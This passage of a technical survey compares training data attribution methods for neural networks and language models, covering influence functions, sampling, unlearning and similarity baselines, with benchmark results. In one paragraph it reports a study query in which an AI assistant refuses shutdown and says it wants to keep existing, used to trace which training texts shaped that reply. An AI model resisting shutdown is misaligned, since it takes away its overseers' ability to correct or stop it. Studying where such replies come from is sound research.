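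Two masks in a large network are very unlikely to be exact opposites, but small differences in overlap can add up over many training examples. If influences are additive, a rough calculation gives chance errors of about $\sqrt{n/d}$ times the typical influence, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of masked units. With 50,000 examples and 5,000 units, the errors are about three times the typical influence. Feldman and Zhang reduce this kind of noise by averaging over thousands of models, whereas turn-over dropout compares one pair of half-networks for each example.

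Strong influences can still stand out, especially an example's influence on itself. Training several networks with different masks and averaging their scores also helps. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged scores from ten small language models to measure self-influence on Wikipedia text. Rare surnames in a cast list scored particularly high, since the models could learn little about them from other passages.

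### Tests of turn-over dropout

Kobayashi and colleagues did not compare their scores with leave-one-out retraining, even in the appendices. They came closest to a retraining test in a data-cleaning experiment. They trained BERT on film reviews and removed the 1% of those reviews with the most negative average influence on 200 electronics reviews. They then retrained the model without turn-over dropout and tested it on other electronics reviews. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.3%, whereas removing a random 1% gave 76.8%.

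These are averages of four runs, and accuracy without cleaning had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The result suggests that the removed reviews were harmful as a group, but it doesn't show whether the method can accurately estimate the influence of a single review.

In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021), Liu, Lin and Jaggi later applied the masks to all layers, but measured only self-influence. They gave 20,000 MNIST images random labels, and these images generally got higher scores than correctly labelled ones. This supports using turn-over dropout to find examples that a network has to memorise, but doesn't show that it can measure their influence on other queries.

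### The Bayesian influence function

One can also make different versions of a finished model by making small random changes to its parameters. For each version, we record the loss on a training example and the loss on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training on the example probably lowered the loss on the query. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an estimator in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

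They start from a probability distribution over parameters in which a lower training loss means a higher probability. If each training example has a weight $w_i$, normally 1, the distribution is

$$p_w(\theta)\propto\varphi(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\,L(z_i,\theta)\Big)$$

where φ is a prior, chosen before looking at the data. The query's average loss under this distribution is

$$\mathbb E_w[L_q]=\frac{\int L(q,\theta)\,\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_iw_iL(z_i,\theta)}\,d\theta}{\int\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_iw_iL(z_i,\theta)}\,d\theta}$$

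Differentiating with respect to $w_i$ puts a factor of $-L(z_i,\theta)$ inside both integrals. Writing $L_i$ for this example's loss, the quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E_w[L_q]}{\partial w_i}=-\mathbb E[L_iL_q]+\mathbb E[L_i]\,\mathbb E[L_q]=-\mathrm{Cov}(L_i,L_q)$$

Removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated influence is the covariance itself:

$$I(i,q)\approx\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\big)$$

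Kreer and colleagues keep the minus sign, so in their paper a helpful example has a negative score.

### Recovering the classical formula

Suppose the total training loss is quadratic, with its minimum at $\hat\theta$, and the prior is flat. The distribution is then a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$. The Hessian of the total loss is $nH$, so the parameters have the covariance matrix $(nH)^{-1}$. If the losses on the example and the query are nearly straight lines over the range of the samples, each changes by its gradient times the change in the parameters. Their covariance is therefore

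$$\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top(nH)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)=\frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

which is the influence function of Koh and Liang. If the two losses are curved, the covariance has a further term, $\frac12\mathrm{tr}\big(H_q(nH)^{-1}H_i(nH)^{-1}\big)$, where $H_q$ and $H_i$ are their own Hessians. This term shrinks as $1/n^2$.

The extra term doesn't correct the errors that come from removing an example completely. In the four-number example, a model estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and removing the 10 changes the loss on a query of 2.5 by −1.0. The influence function predicts −2.25. The Bayesian version is little better at −2.22, because it also extrapolates from the derivative at the original weight to removal.

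For a real network, Kreer and colleagues replace the prior with a penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$, which keeps the samples near the trained parameters $\theta^*$. The same calculation gives a damped influence function, with $\gamma$ added to the diagonal of $nH$. The covariance exists even if the Hessian has no inverse, and computing it doesn't require approximating the network's curvature.

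### Sampling the parameters

To draw samples, Kreer and colleagues start at the trained parameters $\theta^*$ and repeat a modified training step. Each step moves the parameters to reduce the loss on a random batch, pulls them back towards $\theta^*$, and adds random noise. After each step, they record the network's loss on each training example and query. The covariances between the training examples' losses and the queries' losses give the scores for every pair at once.

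Sampling weights resembles random projection. When a sample changes the parameters by a small random vector, each example's loss changes by the dot product of its gradient with that vector, so $N$ samples reduce each gradient to $N$ dot products without computing the gradient itself. The samples spread further in flat directions, which has the same effect as multiplying by the inverse Hessian. But the results are noisy. With 400 independent samples, the typical error in the correlation between two unrelated examples is 0.05, and successive samples are not fully independent.

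The sampling settings also affect what the method measures. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 400 samples, a $\gamma$ of 10,000, and a training loss scaled as if there were only 200 examples. In the quadratic approximation, these settings correspond to an influence function with damping of 10,000/200 = 50, so the curvature would matter much only in the sharpest directions.

### Accuracy and cost of the Bayesian version

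On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues compared the method with EK-FAC for a ResNet-9 with 2 million parameters. The two methods had similar linear datamodeling scores (LDS), and both did better than gradient similarity and a single-model version of TRAK. EK-FAC was about five times as fast. The scores varied considerably between random seeds. As written, their LDS formula ranks the queries within each subset instead of the subsets for each query, so the figures aren't comparable with those in other papers.

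The method did worse on Pythia-14M, a very small language model that Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Even after a wide search for good settings, its LDS was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain gradient dot product. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

Its speed looks better on larger models. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested, which have up to 2.8 billion parameters. This comparison covered only running time and memory use, not accuracy, because retraining would have taken too much computation.

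EK-FAC was slow here largely because it first had to estimate the curvature from a million text samples, which took most of its running time when there were only 400 sequences to score. It would be faster than the Bayesian method for searching a large training set, because the Bayesian method needs a forward pass over every training sequence for each of its 2,000 samples, whereas EK-FAC with query batching computes each training gradient only once.

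The method is better suited to studying a few texts in detail, since it can record a separate loss for every token and compare all pairs of tokens at once. In Pythia-2.8B, losses were strongly correlated between words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three".

### Training on the query

Random changes to the parameters provide little information about any particular query. A more direct method is to train the model on the query for a few steps and see which training examples' losses change. Influence methods usually measure how training on an example changes the query's loss, but for small steps the two effects are nearly equal. If we add $\eta g_q$ to the parameters, where $g_q$ is the gradient of the query's loss and $\eta$ is small, the loss on example $i$ changes by about $\eta\,g_i^\top g_q$. Adding $\eta g_i$ instead, where $g_i$ is the gradient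 of the example's loss, changes the query's loss by about the same amount.

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, use this symmetry to score whole data sets. Unlearning each training set, by taking steps that raise the loss on it, requires one run per set, while unlearning the query requires only one run in total. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on two collections of four small tasks, then repeated the training without each task in turn to measure its effect. The scores from unlearning the query matched the measured effects more closely than gradient similarity or influence functions did.

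Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, extend the idea to individual passages and free-form text. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model. It trains one for ten steps to make the query more likely, giving parameters $\theta_-$, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, giving $\theta_+$. Each step divides the gradient by a rough estimate of the curvature for each parameter. The score of a passage is

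$$\big|L(z_i,\theta_-)-L(z_i,\theta_+)\big|$$

Using both directions makes the estimate more accurate. If the two copies move equally far in opposite directions, the curvature of the passage's loss adds the same amount to both losses and cancels in the difference. Berdoz and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2-style model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. They took one further training step on the three top-ranked passages and measured the relative change in the query's probability. The change was 101% when the ranking used both directions, 83% when it used only the less likely copy, and 23% when it used only the more likely one.

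In the same test with ten passages, the change was 78% for DABGO and 57% for BM25. For TrackStar it was 9%, about the same as for random passages. But the test favours DABGO. It measures how a step on a passage changes the query, and DABGO ranks passages by how steps on the query change them. For small steps, these quantities are almost the same. Berdoz and colleagues also ran TrackStar without the query matrix that Chang and colleagues had used to improve it.

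Retraining gives more independent evidence. For four texts generated by a model trained on old books, Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the generated texts rose more when they removed DABGO's choices than when they removed those of BM25, TrackStar or a text-embedding model. The test used only four queries, though, and neighbouring passages overlapped by half. Removing a single passage therefore usually left all its text in the data, so a method could do well by choosing neighbours together.

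Because the score uses an absolute value, DABGO doesn't distinguish helpful passages from harmful ones. Keeping the sign would fix this, since $L(z_i,\theta_+)-L(z_i,\theta_-)$ is positive for helpful passages. The amount of computation is harder to reduce, because each new query requires two forward passes over the whole training set.

### Training on the example in advance

Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, do the expensive work before any query arrives. For each training example, they continue training the finished model in two ways, once with the example's weight raised by a small fraction ε and once with it lowered by the same fraction. They store both versions. For any query, the estimated influence is then

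$$\hat I(i,q)=\frac{L(q,\theta_{\text{lowered}})-L(q,\theta_{\text{raised}})}{2\varepsilon}$$

which takes two forward passes and no gradients.

To see why this approximates an influence function, suppose that the original model is at a minimum and we train for $T$ steps with learning rate η. To first order, the difference between the stored versions is

$$\theta_{\text{lowered}}-\theta_{\text{raised}}\approx\frac{2\varepsilon}{n}\Big(\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^t\Big)\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

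The bracket contains the same series that LiSSA uses, and it approaches $H^{-1}$ as $T$ grows if the curvature is positive and the steps are small enough. Ma and Nyarko add damping to meet these conditions. Multiplying by the query's gradient and dividing by $2\varepsilon$ gives the classical formula.

They tested the method on a digit classifier with about 110,000 parameters. The method had an LDS of 0.49 and matched or beat the others in the benchmark. But its correlation with leave-one-out retraining was only 0.022, so it could predict the combined effects of large changes to the training data but not the effects of single removals. Accuracy improved quickly over the first 200 training steps and then levelled off. With a large learning rate, it eventually fell, probably because the parameters moved too far for the linear approximation to hold.

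Storage limits the method to a small number of sources. Storing two versions of a model with 8 billion parameters for each of a million examples would take 32 petabytes. Ma and Nyarko suggest that an AI company could use the method to pay publishers according to their influence on each answer. The company could store one pair of versions for each publisher instead of one for each document. But a publisher's archive may be a large part of the training data, and the derivation applies only to slight changes in weight.

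## Accuracy against cost across the methods

Researchers usually test a new method in conditions that suit it, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. The table summarises what each main method estimates, what it requires and where it tends to fail. $n$ is the number of training examples, and a gradient pass means computing a gradient for each one.

| Method | What it estimates | Changes to training | Extra storage | Preparation | Work per query | Where it fails |
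|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset retraining, datamodels | Average effect over retrained models | None | Retrained models or their outputs | Thousands of training runs | One forward pass per retrained model | Weak influences, large models |
| Influence function with LiSSA | Effect of a slight change in weight, near the trained parameters | None | Little | None | One iterative solve and a gradient pass | Retraining from scratch, networks far from a minimum |
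| FastIF | The same, for preselected examples | None | One representation per example | $n$ forward passes | One solve and the candidates' gradients | Influential examples outside the candidates |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | The same as LiSSA, with approximate curvature | None | Curvature factors | Two passes through the data | A gradient pass, shared by queries asked together | As for LiSSA, and queries that arrive later |
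| LoGRA, LoRIF, TrackStar | The same, from compressed gradients (TrackStar only ranks) | None | One short gradient per example | A gradient pass | One gradient and $n$ dot products | Weak influences, very large training sets |
| TracIn | Credit for lowering the loss in one run | Saved checkpoints | The checkpoints | None | A gradient pass per checkpoint | Predicting the effect of removal |
| SOURCE | Average effect of removal, followed through training | Saved checkpoints | Checkpoints and their curvature | A curvature estimate per checkpoint | A gradient pass per checkpoint | Runs that change sharply within a segment |
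| AdamW-influence, compressed | Effect of removal on one run | Recording gradients and optimiser averages | Short gradients from every step | One sweep backwards through the record | One gradient and $n$ dot products | Long runs, high learning rates |
| MAGIC | Effect of removal on one run | Deterministic, smooth training | A few saved states | None | About one training run | Long runs, many queries |
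| LQF | Effect of removal on a linear model | A linear model replaces the network | Curvature factors | A curvature estimate | One solve and a gradient pass | Tasks that need new features |
| TRAK | Average effect on the logit | Extra networks | Short gradients for each network | Several training runs and gradient passes | One gradient and $n$ dot products per network | A single finished model |
| Turn-over dropout | Difference between two halves of a network | A fixed mask for each example | A random seed | None | $2n$ forward passes | Chance differences between the halves |
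| Bayesian influence function | Average effect over nearby parameters | None | Recorded losses | Sampling the parameters | $n$ forward passes per sample, shared by queries | Large training sets |
| Hidden-state similarity | Resemblance inside the model | None | One representation per example | $n$ forward passes | One forward pass and $n$ comparisons | Influence without resemblance |
| BM25 | Shared keywords | None | A word index | Indexing the text | A keyword search | Paraphrases |

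### Accuracy and time on the same models

*Bergson* compares four of these methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Over 50 queries and 400 retrained models, the average linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The experiment follows the setup of Ilyas and Engstrom, which suits MAGIC.

In *dattri-LLM*, a paper on a rival library, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also measured running time and tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model for 16 more steps on 512 short blocks of Wikipedia text. They then repeated those steps 50 times, each time leaving out a different block and keeping everything else the same. The next table shows the average Spearman correlation between estimated and measured changes in loss, and the time needed to score all 64 queries on one GPU. A dash means the method ran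 out of memory or disk space.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 in 1,137 s | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, compressed | 0.76 in 28 s | 0.64 in 103 s | 0.63 in 170 s |
| MAGIC | 0.83 in 1,265 s | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.77 in 846 s | 0.28 in 28,026 s | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 in 17 s | 0.43 in 447 s | 0.40 in 3,444 s |
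| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 in 15 s | 0.42 in 50 s | 0.30 in 126 s |
| TrackStar | 0.52 in 34 s | 0.33 in 289 s | 0.37 in 368 s |

On GPT-2, MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar rank in the same order as in *Bergson*. On Qwen, however, SOURCE did worse than EK-FAC and took over 60 times as long. MAGIC's correlation of 0.83 is well below its LDS of 0.98. One possible reason is the value of a small constant in Adam that affects how smoothly its updates respond to the data. *Bergson* describes this setting as sensitive and uses its own value, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the usual one.

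The test favours AdamW-influence, which three of the library's five authors had helped to develop. Training lasts only 16 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.00001, so little straight-line error can build up. The times also exclude the training run, during which AdamW-influence records its gradients. Still, the compressed version clearly led on both larger models, so recording gradients during a short fine-tuning run seems well worth doing.

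Running times also depend heavily on the software. With full gradients on Qwen, EK-FAC had a correlation of 0.43 in both libraries but took 447 seconds in dattri-LLM and 4,560 in Bergson. When running times in two papers differ by a few times, the difference may therefore be due mostly to the software rather than the methods.

### Queries, access and model size

MAGIC needs a pass back through training for each query, but a single query can cover a whole capability. *Bergson* describes an experiment that fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, using low-rank fine-tuning to reduce the computation. With one query, MAGIC scored every training token for its influence on the model's average performance on a set of biosecurity questions. Removing the top-ranked 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003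 for a random 10%.

The library also offers two ways to store the run. The original algorithm saves a number of states that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, but it repeatedly recomputes parts of the run. The alternative avoids most of this recomputation by saving more states, and their number grows with the square root of the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, a 10,000-step run would need about 13 states with the first method and 100 with the second.

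Methods that share the training gradients across queries need much less compute when there are many queries. Liu and colleagues timed EK-FAC on a model with 410 million parameters and 1,024 training sequences. One query took 223 seconds and 16 took 230. If new queries keep arriving, storing compressed gradients avoids repeating the gradient pass but loses some accuracy.

Access to the training run matters as much as the number of queries. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen usually release only the final parameters, so outsiders can't apply MAGIC or SOURCE to the pretraining, though they can apply them to their own fine-tuning. With only a finished model, the main options are influence functions with EK-FAC or compressed gradients, and even these need the original training data. Someone who has yet to train the model has more options, such as saving gradients during training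 with Bergson, which adds an estimated 17% to the running time.

For small models, retraining on random subsets may be practical and avoids most of the approximations. For large ones, memory often determines which methods can run. On a single machine with eight GPUs, *Bergson* reports completing gradient dot products for a model with 72 billion parameters, but EK-FAC only for models of up to 14 billion. Liu and colleagues compressed the gradients, which let them run both methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four larger GPUs. EK-FAC processed 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second, compared with 6.9 for dot products, so including curvature reduced the speed by only about a fifth. At that speed, EK-FAC would take about four days to process a billion tokens.

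### Hidden-state similarity as a rival

A much simpler approach is to find training examples that resemble the query. One version, which needs no gradients, represents each text by the model's final-layer vector at the last token and ranks the training examples by their cosine similarity to the query.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared this baseline with gradient dot products and with influence functions computed using LiSSA and DataInf. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with low-rank corrections on data containing some harmful answers. For each harmful answer the models then produced, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was also harmful.

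When half of the data was harmful, all the methods had accuracies of 92.5% to 97.5% on Llama. When only 8% was harmful, hidden-state similarity still scored 97.7%, but DataInf scored 7.3%, LiSSA 0.3% and dot products 0.1%. In another test, a method was right if its top-ranked example expressed the same emotion as the query. Hidden-state similarity was right 88.5% of the time on Llama, and the others 27% to 33%. On simple arithmetic problems, every method scored at least 98%.

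These tests assume that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the query. Li and colleagues didn't check this assumption by removing examples and retraining, but they did fine-tune new models on the examples that each method selected. On two of three data sets, the examples chosen by hidden-state similarity gave better accuracy. This shows that those examples were useful for training, but not that the original model's answers depended on them.

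Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. The first is that the Hessian has strong curvature in only a few directions, so applying its damped inverse is almost the same as dividing by a constant. This holds only in the flat directions. Training gradients often have large components in the sharp directions, so curvature could still matter. DataInf can also wrongly produce nearly constant values, as the example with orthogonal gradients showed.

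The second is that it's hard to know when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients stay unstable. The third is that changes in the parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. However, influence functions multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length but different direction can have very different estimated effects.

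A simpler explanation may account for part of the failure: none of the three gradient-based methods normalised the gradients.

### Finding an example and removing it

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of method on a wider range of tasks in *DATE-LM*. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. They scored each method's ranking of the examples by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all the unsafe examples come first. On Llama-3.1-8B, hidden-state similarity scored 0.99 and LESS 0.63. The gradient dot product scored 0.37, or 0.57 when normalised to give cosine similarity.

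Adding examples of the model refusing unsafe requests lowered the score for hidden-state similarity to 0.59 and for gradient cosine to 0.44. Both methods often failed to distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer to a similar request. The score for Wildguard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. A classifier is therefore the better tool for finding unsafe data.

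The choice of query can matter more than the method. On a 1-billion-parameter model, LESS had a perfect score on one data set when the queries used reference answers, but it scored 0.002 when they used the model's own unsafe answers.

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether the models depended on the examples that each method found. They fine-tuned models on a set of facts after altering some of them, for example by changing an answer from Italy to Canada. They then used each method to look for the sources of the false answers, removed the ten top-ranked examples for each altered answer, and retrained. They ran a similar test with FTRACE, a standard collection of facts and passages. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Recall is the share of the relevant examples that appeared in the top 50.

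| Test | BM25 | Hidden-state similarity | Gradient cosine | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered facts: recall | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Altered facts: false answers left after removal | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| FTRACE: recall | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| FTRACE: correct answers left after removal | 0.39 | 0.40 | – | 0.29 |

Hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine found the altered facts equally well, but removing the examples selected by gradient cosine eliminated nearly all the false answers, while removing those selected by hidden-state similarity left 20%. On FTRACE, BM25 found most of the passages that stated the facts and LESS found almost none, yet removing the examples selected by LESS did more damage. Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared TRAK with BM25.

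LESS did slightly worse than hidden-state similarity at removing the false answers, so using gradients doesn't guarantee an advantage. Jiao and colleagues don't report results for removing random examples, so it's unclear how much of the damage came simply from having less training data.

Similarity baselines are still attractive because they take little compute and often find what a person is looking for. BM25 doesn't even need access to the model. But these baselines don't estimate a counterfactual. BM25 gives a passage the same score whether or not the model trained on it. Hidden-state similarity can also rank an unseen passage first, and its scores don't distinguish examples that lowered the query's loss from those that raised it. Gradient similarity can give unseen passages high scores too, but it predicts the effect of taking a training step on those passages.

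### Agreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods directly with one another. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. They then compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

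Three tests measured how closely the methods agreed. The first checked whether two methods treated the same documents as similar to one another, and the second computed the rank correlation between their scores for a query. The third took 2,000 random pairs of documents per query and measured how often one method's scores predicted which document the other would rank higher, where chance accuracy is 50%.

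Methods in the same family generally treated the same documents as similar, but their scores agreed only moderately. Agreement between families was low, and the rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when word-based methods were compared with embedding methods. The pattern was similar across models.

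Some pairs of gradient methods had high pairwise accuracy but almost no rank correlation. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the full ranking, and suggest this explains why different families of methods often do equally well in applications. This is doubtful, because one of their rank correlations, Kendall's tau, is calculated from the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order.

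The prediction test also fits a separate model for each query, and that model can reverse the first method's order if doing so improves accuracy. An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a tau of about +0.5 or −0.5. If the average tau is still near zero, the two methods must agree on some queries and give roughly opposite rankings on others. One method couldn't safely replace the other unless we knew on which queries they agree.

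### What disagreement means for removal

Two uncorrelated rankings can't both predict the results of retraining very accurately. The squares of their correlations with the measured influences add up to at most 1, so if one method's correlation is 0.8, the other's is at most 0.6. But disagreement doesn't show which method is better, and Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining to find out.

A low correlation between two methods' rankings doesn't show that either method is worthless. Two uncorrelated rankings could each have a correlation of 0.4 with the measured influences, close to what EK-FAC achieved on the larger models. Averaging their ranks would then raise the correlation to about 0.57. Schoenegger and Roth also suggest combining families of methods, but nobody has shown that similarity scores contain enough independent information about the effects of removing training examples for this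 to work.

Low agreement between families is a clear reason not to use a low-compute method from one family to shortlist examples for a compute-heavy method from another. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing both methods from the same family. Their advice fits FastIF's results, where a shortlist based on internal representations missed many of the most influential examples.

### What it means for selecting data

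Disagreement matters much less when choosing training data, because many different subsets can produce equally good models. Jiao and colleagues selected 10% of a million web documents for further training of a model with 1 billion parameters. At the later of two starting checkpoints, the average score on seven benchmarks was 50.26 for both BM25 and gradient cosine, 50.23 for hidden-state similarity and 49.83 for random selection. A classifier that rated documents by educational value scored highest, at 50.63. Different random seeds changed the averages by up to 0.1, so BM25, gradient cosine and hidden-state similarity were effectively tied, but selecting and training with gradient cosine took 11 times as much computation as with BM25.

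They also chose 10,000 examples for instruction tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, aiming at one benchmark at a time.

| Selection method | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Hidden states, last token | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| Hidden states, weighted average | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
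| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

LESS scored slightly below the average of the random selections on all three benchmarks, although Xia and colleagues had found that it beat random selection in every setting they tried. Jiao and colleagues used one checkpoint instead of several, which may have weakened LESS. The random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on the same benchmark, so most of the gaps between methods are too small to rank them. But the weighted average of hidden states did at least as well as LESS on every benchmark with about half the computation. For selecting data, it makes sense to try random selection and a similarity baseline before computing gradients.

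## What influence estimates show about language models

Explaining an existing output requires finding the particular training text it depended on, which choosing training data does not. Researchers began using influence estimates to find this text for large language models in 2023, and have only recently checked some of their findings by retraining.

### How concentrated influence is

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC influence functions to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The queries included simple facts, arithmetic, code and replies from an AI assistant, and the training examples were pretraining sequences of 512 tokens.

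Influence was uneven but not dominated by a few sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a sequence multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries shown had a sequence above 1. Grosse and colleagues conclude that these answers drew on many sequences together. Famous quotations were the exception. When the model had to continue one, the top-ranked sequences always contained the exact passage.

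The percentages probably understate how concentrated influence is. They leave out negative scores, so small random errors add to the total when they would cancel in a full sum.

### More abstract matches in larger models

In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it wanted to go on existing. The 20 most influential training sequences for the smallest model shared short strings with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence came from a science-fiction story in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The change was similar for a math question about a girl selling clips. An influential sequence for the smallest model was a legal text about the clips on an elevator cable, while one for the largest was a worked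 calculation of how many friends some girls had on average.

These examples are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues chose which ones to show. They usually skipped sequences whose influence scores came from only a few tokens, though they did not know whether those scores were errors.

A test with translations gives better evidence, because shared words can't explain much of the influence between languages. The test measured how much the ten English sequences with the most influence on an English query also influenced its Korean and Turkish translations. In the smallest model, they had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size.

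### Word order

Grosse and colleagues also wrote artificial training sentences about invented people and substances. The query was about the first president of the Republic of Astrobia, and the answer was "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences with the office before the name had high influence, even when reworded. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence. Removing the office from that sentence made no difference, so its remaining influence came from the name alone.

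Order also mattered in translation. For an English-to-Mandarin query, one training sequence with the English first had an influence of 0.116. Putting the Mandarin first lowered it to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

One proposed explanation is that a network represents input words in its lower layers and predicts the next words in its upper layers. Training on a name as input may therefore do little to help the network predict it. But influence functions describe small changes around the trained parameters, so a full training run could still teach the reverse order in ways they don't capture.

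### Facts and reasoning

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 queries of each kind, for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence the answers to others of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, the most influential documents often contained code or formulas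 for calculating it. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models had learned procedures rather than stored answers.

Code was over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents, so the result doesn't show that adding code would improve a model's arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues checked their method by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data, where removing the documents with the highest influence lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

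Chang and colleagues studied facts on a much larger scale, with the compressed-gradient method TrackStar. BM25 was better at finding sentences that stated a fact, but a training step on the examples TrackStar ranked highest raised the probability of the answer more. Many of those examples didn't state the fact. Some mentioned a name from the fact, and others made a type of answer more likely, such as a common country. The two rankings became more alike as models grew and trained on more text. Results from the larger model of Ruis and colleagues seem to show the opposite, but only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both of their models.

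Retrieval scores also depend on the number of candidates. Chang and colleagues repeated an earlier test of TRAK with about 300 distractors per query and got a score of 0.401, where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, the score was 0.001.

### Removing a pattern and looking for it

None of these three studies involved retraining a model on altered pretraining data. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in 2026 with GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They directly retested whether influence estimates identify text that states a fact. They also provided a little evidence on abstraction, but didn't revisit the word-order effect or which documents influence reasoning.

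They tested four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, in four steps:

1. Find every training sentence that contains the pattern, using a program that labels grammar. For a fact, find the sentences that name both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and for rarer entities also those that name only one.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences, from the same initial parameters.
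3. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. For grammar, "right" means giving a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical wrong one.
4. Rank about 5 million training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten contain the pattern or both entities.

The ranking uses the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the wrong one. A training sentence with an influence of 5.0 on "The boy hurt himself" and 4.9 on "The boy hurt herself" probably affects how the model handles boys or injuries, and its score is only 0.1.

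The table shows the best precision that any of the three influence methods achieved in the top ten, and how BM25 compared.

| Removed material | Example | Best precision | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
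| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | Warsaw, capital, Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw, capital, Poland | 26% | Lower |

BM25's scores depend heavily on the subtraction. The two reflexive sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so BM25 effectively searches for "himself", and nearly every sentence with that word contains the pattern. For a fact, the subtraction leaves only the answer, such as "Poland", so a sentence that mentions Poland scores as well as one that mentions both Warsaw and Poland. BM25 did much better on facts when it used the correct statement alone. Its low score on facts in the table is therefore no reason to reject Chang and colleagues' finding that keyword search is better at locating stated facts.

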